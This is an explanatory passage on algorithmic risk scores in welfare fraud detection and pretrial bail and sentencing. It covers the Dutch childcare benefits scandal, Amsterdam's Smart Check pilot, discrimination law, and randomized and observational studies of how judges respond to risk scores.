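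The data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners' right to the benefit depends on whether they live in the country lawfully, which the model did not consider, and Toeslagen could have used less intrusive data. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*) and a further €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (EDPB, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*).

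The national human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, studied the effects of the whole process. It found that in 2014 the benefits office was twice as likely to refuse automatic payments to applicants from ethnic minorities as to other applicants, according to DutchNews' *Ethnic minority parents were treated more harshly by tax officials* (2022). The institute concluded that there was enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, so when a parent complains, the office must now prove that it did not discriminate in that case.

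### Three places to correct a score

Deleting a characteristic leaves its proxies in the data, so designers have developed ways to correct for it. They can change the data before building a model, change how the model learns, or adjust the decision threshold afterward.

A common way to change the data is reweighting, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012. It gives past cases different weights so that the recorded outcome is equally common in each group. In the city's 1,000 applications, 120 (12%) had errors. If errors had been equally common in both groups, citizens would have had 96 and foreigners 24, but they had 80 and 40. Each citizen's application with an error therefore gets a weight of 96/80, or 1.2, and each foreigner's application with an error gets 24/40, or 0.6. Applications without errors get 0.98 for citizens and 1.1 for foreigners.

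In the weighted records, the error rate is 12% both for people who moved and for people who did not. The question about moving no longer predicts anything, so the model does not use it. This improves the score if caseworkers had been too strict with foreigners. If foreigners did make errors twice as often, the score now understates their risk and overstates that of citizens. The designers cannot learn from reweighting which of these is true.

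The second approach changes what the model tries to achieve during training. A model normally minimizes its prediction errors. Designers can tell it to minimize

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups)

where the gap might be the difference in false positive rates. With λ at zero this is an ordinary model, and a larger λ gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap. The designers need to know people's groups during training, but an official scoring a new applicant does not.

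A model that must select more people from a group, but cannot use group membership, may reward irrelevant traits that are common in that group. In a 2018 hiring example by Zachary Lipton, Julian McAuley and Alexandra Chouldechova, a model required to select more women without using sex rewarded long hair. This helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women, although hair length had no bearing on the job. Using sex openly would have been less arbitrary.

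The third approach, setting a separate threshold for each group, is the most direct and the easiest to reverse, but also the most open to legal challenge.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a welfare score called Smart Check in 2019, after the childcare scandal came to light. Caseworkers read every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could flag fewer applications with greater accuracy, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

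The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, age and nationality, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

The city also chose a definition of fairness in advance. It wanted the same share of each group as a whole to face a needless investigation, which is a different measure from the false positive rate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

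| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 67% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be investigated needlessly. The ratio of false positive rates was 1.7. Yet flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct. COMPAS showed the same pattern, and base rates again help to explain it. The figures imply that staff judged about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones worth investigating. These figures are not enough to determine whether the difference was real or reflected staff prejudice.

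The model had a larger bias against people with non-Western nationality, whom it wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate for Western nationals. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city responded by reweighting the past investigations. Among applications worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the rest, it did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in how often a flag was right grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. A model with better information could have narrowed several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it says that such a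 trade-off is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ.

The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in 2023. The bias was now reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

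The extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversal. The model was trained on applications that caseworkers already found suspicious, more than half of which deserved investigation. Most new applications are in order, so a threshold that suited the training applications flagged too many people. Raising the threshold would probably have fixed this.

The reversal may have occurred because reweighting balances the groups in one set of past cases but doesn't guarantee balance when different people apply. Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 20% of them and 16.4% of the men, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but the difference would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

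In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Staff had wanted another year to improve the model. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do.

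It is unclear whether dropping the model was fairer. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups the model had wrongly flagged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made this point to the journalists. The best argument for dropping it came from welfare recipients on an advisory council, who had opposed the project from the start. They estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent and considered it disproportionate to score every applicant, an objection that would apply even if the model's error rates were equal across groups.

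### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

Most legal systems distinguish between using a protected characteristic and applying a neutral rule that has unequal effects. Europeans call the first direct discrimination, and Americans call it disparate treatment. The Dutch nationality indicator is an example of the first, because it gave people a worse score for being foreign. Jan-Peter Loof, a legal scholar, cautions that it is harder to say whether the wider affair was direct discrimination. EU law almost never permits direct discrimination by race, even when the statistics are good.

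A neutral rule with unequal effects can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is a proportionate way of achieving it. An agency that scores people by distance or income can therefore defend the score by showing that it works and that no milder method would do. The Dutch student-grant agency was in a poor position to do so because it had never evaluated its score. Some criteria are also hard to classify. The human rights institute's *Discriminatie door risicoprofielen* counts birth outside the Netherlands as a criterion related to origin, although many people born abroad are Dutch.

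American law tightly limits the use of different thresholds for different groups. In 1991 Congress barred employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, by race, sex, religion or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Courts also apply their strictest constitutional test when a government classifies people by race. A court that used one bail threshold for Black defendants and another for white ones would almost certainly fail that test.

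Corrections at the design stage are easier to defend legally. The *Ricci* majority said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to every group. Choosing better inputs or a better outcome to predict fits that description. The legal position of reweighting is less certain, because it uses each person's race to build the score, though not to apply it.

### The duty to check

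Two courts outside the United States have ruled against agencies without finding that their tools were biased. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five psychological and risk-assessment tools that the prison service used on him, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners. The service had known of the concern for years and kept using the tools without doing research to settle it. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including his discrimination claim, because he had not proved that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

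Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition after its cameras had probably scanned his face while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the legal duty of British public bodies to consider how their actions affect equality, because it had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable race or sex bias. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. The force still had to check for bias even though an officer looked at each match before acting on it and the manufacturer kept the details of its training data confidential.

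These rulings matter because Ewert and Bridges could not have tested the tools themselves, and an agency that has never tested a tool for bias has no findings to disclose. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

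Testing a score for bias requires data on the characteristic it leaves out, and using that data can conflict with privacy law. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Courts can also stop a system on privacy grounds without any test for bias. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for finding welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*, the court noted a risk that the system would link people to fraud because of poverty or an immigrant background.

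### Weaker enforcement in the United States and a delay in Europe

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, then told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by recipients of federal money, including most police departments and state courts.

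The Title VI change matters for risk scores because only the government could enforce the disparate impact rules. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. A defendant who thinks a bail score is unfair to Black people now has to prove intentional discrimination, which is very hard when the formula does not use race. Protection against disparate impact is more secure in employment, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 and workers can still bring their own cases.

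In Europe, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including checks of the data for bias, were due to apply to most of the uses described here from August 2, 2026. An agreement in May 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell. The delay does not affect the Act's bans, which took effect in February 2025 and include a ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Equality and data protection law, the basis for the findings against the Dutch childcare model, also still applies.

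## What judges do with risk scores

A judge can follow a risk score, ignore it, or follow it only for some defendants. A score with equal error rates can therefore lead to unequal decisions, while decisions can become more equal even with a skewed score, as apparently happened in Allegheny County. To tell whether a score made decisions more or less equal, researchers need to know what judges would have decided without it.

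Judges' own decisions also show racial disparities. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull, who measured the racial gap in a New York bail algorithm, studied the city's judges in a 2022 paper. They estimated that about two thirds of the difference between white and Black release rates remained when they compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

### The New York simulation

Much of the optimism about bail algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. The model used the charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race or sex. It predicted missed court dates because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court.

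Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of these released defendants missed court. That alone does not prove the model would do better, because of the selective labels problem. Like Arnold and colleagues, the researchers got around it by comparing judges who received cases almost at random but differed in leniency.

If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and have the model pick the 10 riskiest to detain. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge. The researchers can then compare missed court dates in the two groups without guessing how any detained defendant would have behaved, and they found that the model's group missed fewer.

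This comparison covers only rules that detain more people than the lenient judges did. To simulate a rule that would also free people whom judges had detained, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. At the same detention rate, the model would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have detained 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Arrests for violent crime would have fallen too. When the researchers required the rule to release each racial group at the same rate, it would still have cut missed court dates by about 23%.

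These figures rest on three assumptions. The first is that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, but a judge may have detained someone for a reason not in the record, such as threatening a witness in the courtroom. The second is that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates, but when a man is accused of beating his partner, a judge may detain him to protect the partner, whatever the law says. The third is that the court would obey the rule in every case.

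Ashesh Rambachan relaxed the first two assumptions in a later study of New York's judges. According to Courthouse News, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This result is more cautious than the simulation's because it allows for the possibility that the other judges had unusual priorities or knew something the records did not contain.

### Kentucky's fading effect

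The third assumption did not hold in real courts. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. A 2011 law required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the recommended outcome for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges only had to give a reason to override the recommendation.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson used records of more than a million cases to see what changed. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

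The effect on releases was smaller from the start, because some defendants would have paid their bail anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Missed court dates and pretrial arrests also increased, so Kentucky faced a tradeoff that the New York simulation had suggested could be avoided.

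Much the same happened in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants from before and after the night the county introduced its score. Release without money bail rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

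The studies of Kentucky seem to disagree about the racial gap. Stevenson found no effect on the gap in detention after allowing for trends that differed by region. A 2019 paper by the economist Alex Albright found that the gap in judges' first bail decisions widened, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties took up the recommendations more than judges elsewhere. Individual judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

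They disagree mostly because they treat geography differently. An analyst who regards county differences as background will remove the part of the gap that arose because rural judges changed more. That distinction would matter little to a Black defendant in Louisville, since white defendants elsewhere in the state got more lenient bail and he did not. The second reason is harder to explain away, though two defendants rated "moderate risk" can face different charges or have different histories.

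### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia scores people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies, and recommends an alternative to prison or jail for those with low scores. The state hoped to divert the least risky quarter from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave high scorers longer sentences and low scorers shorter ones in response to the scores. These changes canceled out, leaving about as many people in prison as before, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

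Part of the reason was that judges kept giving young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame.

Someone who counted only reoffending would record each of these sentences as a prediction error, so Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research may have overestimated how badly judges predict. Their point applies more strongly to sentencing, where blame is supposed to count, than to bail, where the defendant has not been convicted. It still weakens any study that treats every departure from a score as a mistake.

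Virginia's judges softened the score's effect on young defendants, but the scores still made them more likely, relative to older defendants, to go to prison or jail than before. Racial disparities increased in the courts that seemed to use the scores most. In a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations, the racial gap grew slightly and the largest change was more imprisonment of people under 23. Taking away judges' discretion would therefore have brought the score's own disparities into the sentences.

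Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, surveyed Virginia's judges and found them sharply divided over the tool. They also considered a practical explanation for its low use, which is that a judge can send someone to treatment instead of prison only if there is a program nearby.

### The Dane County trial

The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare courts before and after a change in the law, when other things changed too. Kentucky's 2011 law, for example, also reduced penalties for some drug offenses. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a controlled experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every new case, but the judge got a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*,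 describe the design and analyze the first 1,891 defendants.

The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 948 defendants (74%) when the score was provided and 705 of 943 (75%) when it was not, so the score made almost no difference to how often the judge chose a signature bond.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) separated the same cases by the tool's recommendation and found two small changes that offset each other. With the printout, the judge required cash bail a little more often when the tool recommended it and a little less often when it did not. The judge's overall agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points, from about 70% to 75%. The judge's rate of mistakes did not change, where a mistake meant requiring cash bail from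 someone who would have stayed out of trouble or giving a signature bond to someone who did not.

In the early results, the score may also have widened the gap between women and men. The share of women who got a signature bond was 79% without the score and 84% with it, while the share of men was 74% without it and 72% with it. The gap was about 5 points without the score and 12 with it, but only 400 of the defendants were women, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Imai and colleagues called their evidence "suggestive" and saw little effect on racial differences.

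*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. Seeing the score changed judges' decisions modestly. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But the outcomes the county cared about did not change. New arrests during the case occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

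Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, the score did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Second, bail seemed to achieve very little. They estimate that using a small cash bail instead of a signature bond would have kept only about 5% of defendants from being arrested or missing court. For the other 95%, the judge's choice made no difference, so better predictions could not have helped.

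### The same tool in Utah

Results from a second trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in four Utah counties, were published in June 2026. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests from the trial. Judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, and a randomly chosen half of defendants had the score in their file.

The two trials tested the same scores, but each place wrote its own rules for turning a score into a recommendation, and the judges had very different habits to begin with. The percentages are calculated from the two research teams' published counts. The columns marked "without" show how often judges who did not see the tool's recommendation made a decision that differed from it.

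| | Dane County, without | Dane County, with | Utah, without | Utah, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release, judge refused it without cash | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Tool recommended against release, judge released without cash | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Judge refused release without cash, all cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |

The tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and far more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah. Seeing them led Utah's judges to release about 5 more people in every 100 without cash bail, though the judges still rejected most of the recommendations to release.

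Whether Utah gained from judges' use of risk scores depends on how one weighs the harms. In their Utah paper, Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score is not enough, because it predicts what a defendant will do if released but not whether bail would change that. They divide defendants into four types: those who would not be arrested again whether or not the judge imposed bail, those whom bail would stop from offending, those who would be arrested either way, and those who would be arrested only if the judge imposed bail, perhaps because jail made them lose a job. Imposing bail does good only with the second type.

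If 5% of the extra people released in Utah were of the second type, as estimated for Dane County, and we ignore the fourth type, releasing 100 more people would lead to five more arrests and spare 100 people from bail. The score would then be worth having if one needless bail order is more than a twentieth as bad as one arrest. In the researchers' own calculations, too, judges with the score generally do better than judges without it when cash bail is counted as a serious harm. When it is counted as a minor harm, the comparison is often unclear or favors judges without the score.

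### Whether judges override well

A judge who departs from a recommendation may have information the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a court where judges often overrode the algorithm's recommendations. To hold leniency constant, they compared the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who overrides only because she wants to release more people will match the algorithm's rate, while one who overrides because she misjudges risk will have a higher rate.

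About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

In Dane County, by contrast, the judge made fewer mistakes than the tool's recommendations alone would have, and fewer than a large language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The Dane County tool recommended cash for about 36% of defendants, while the judge, without seeing it, required cash for 25%. Most defendants would have stayed out of trouble, so a harsher rule produces more false alarms. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by fixing the release rate, so they measured only how well judges chose whom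 to release. The Dane County judge may have done better mainly by being more lenient.

The Utah figures also suggest that harsh overrides are not all random. Among defendants the tool would have released, 14.0% of those judges refused to release without cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those judges released. Judges had apparently noticed signs of higher risk in the police officer's account of the arrest. But the cash bail itself could have caused some of the later arrests, so the comparison does not settle whether the judges were right.

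### How a score can widen or narrow a gap

Judges can widen racial gaps most directly by overriding recommendations. If they accept a lenient recommendation for 80 of 100 white defendants and 60 of 100 Black defendants with the same score, both groups can be better off than before while the gap between them grows. Albright's Kentucky finding is an example. New York City may have the same problem. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang 2025) reports that the Data Collaborative for Justice found that the city's judges do not follow the recommendations of its current assessment and are not consistent across races.

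A racial gap in release rates can also open when no judge treats defendants differently by race. Suppose a state has a city court with 600 Black and 400 white defendants, and a rural court with 100 Black and 900 white defendants. Both courts release half of each group. The state then introduces a risk score. The city judges ignore it, while the rural judges use it and start releasing 70% of each group. Statewide, 53% of Black defendants and 64% of white defendants are now released, although each court still releases both groups at the same rate. If the city judges had used the score more than the rural judges, the gap would have favored Black defendants.

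The form in which judges get a score also matters. Kentucky's judges had risk scores for decades before the 2011 law added a recommendation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, which suggests that judges were responding to more than the prediction. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame if a released defendant commits a notorious crime.

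Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University, reports in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) that judges used scores selectively, often to move routine cases along or to justify a decision, and discounted them when they felt more was at stake. If judges want to avoid blame, a recommendation to detain is harder to reject than a recommendation to release, because a judge who releases someone against advice takes all the blame for what follows. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* analyzes this in a mathematical model where overruling a recommendation carries a penalty of its own. One remedy it considers is for the tool to make no recommendation in some cases, so that judges rely on their own information.

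A strong default gives the score more influence over decisions. Allegheny County's default apparently did much to narrow its racial gap, partly because screeners had been treating similar families differently. Most courts have chosen weak defaults. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, argue that the way courts have introduced these tools has limited their benefits. That is probably true of detention, but stronger defaults would not necessarily narrow racial gaps. A default brings decisions closer to the score, and Virginia's simulation shows that this can widen them. In general, a stronger default narrows the gap only where judges depart further from equal treatment than the score does.

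### Limits of the evidence

Label bias can distort any of these results that count arrests instead of offenses. Selective labels are less of a problem in the randomized trials, which can compare outcomes for everyone in each group, but they are still a problem for judging whether a particular defendant should have been released.

The trials are too small to show much about how the scores affect racial differences. In the early Dane County data, non-white men got signature bonds less often than white men, by 4.5 percentage points without the score and 3.3 points with it. The margin of error on that change is about 9 points either way, so the finding of "little effect" on racial differences at that stage was compatible with the score having eliminated the gap or nearly tripled it.

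Another weakness of randomizing cases is that the same judge sees cases with and without scores. A judge who gets scores for even-numbered cases may learn from them how much an old missed court date should count, and apply that to the odd-numbered ones. The trial would then understate the score's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated several such habits by dividing the Dane County cases among imaginary judges, and the estimated effect changed with the judges' assumed behavior. Giving scores to some judges and not others would avoid this, but a county has few judges.

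The effects of risk scores are also hard to measure because they can fade. The effect took years to fade in Kentucky and two months in Travis County. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) also found small effects in child protection that weakened as staff got used to the tool. A short study measures the response while the tool is new. Over a longer period, researchers have to separate fading interest from the effects of new judges, new laws and changes in who gets arrested.

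Finally, researchers can measure whether a judge's decisions changed, but they cannot tell whether those decisions were right without assuming what the judge was trying to achieve. Virginia's judges knew that young defendants were more likely to reoffend but were lenient with many of them anyway, and data on reoffending cannot show whether that was right.
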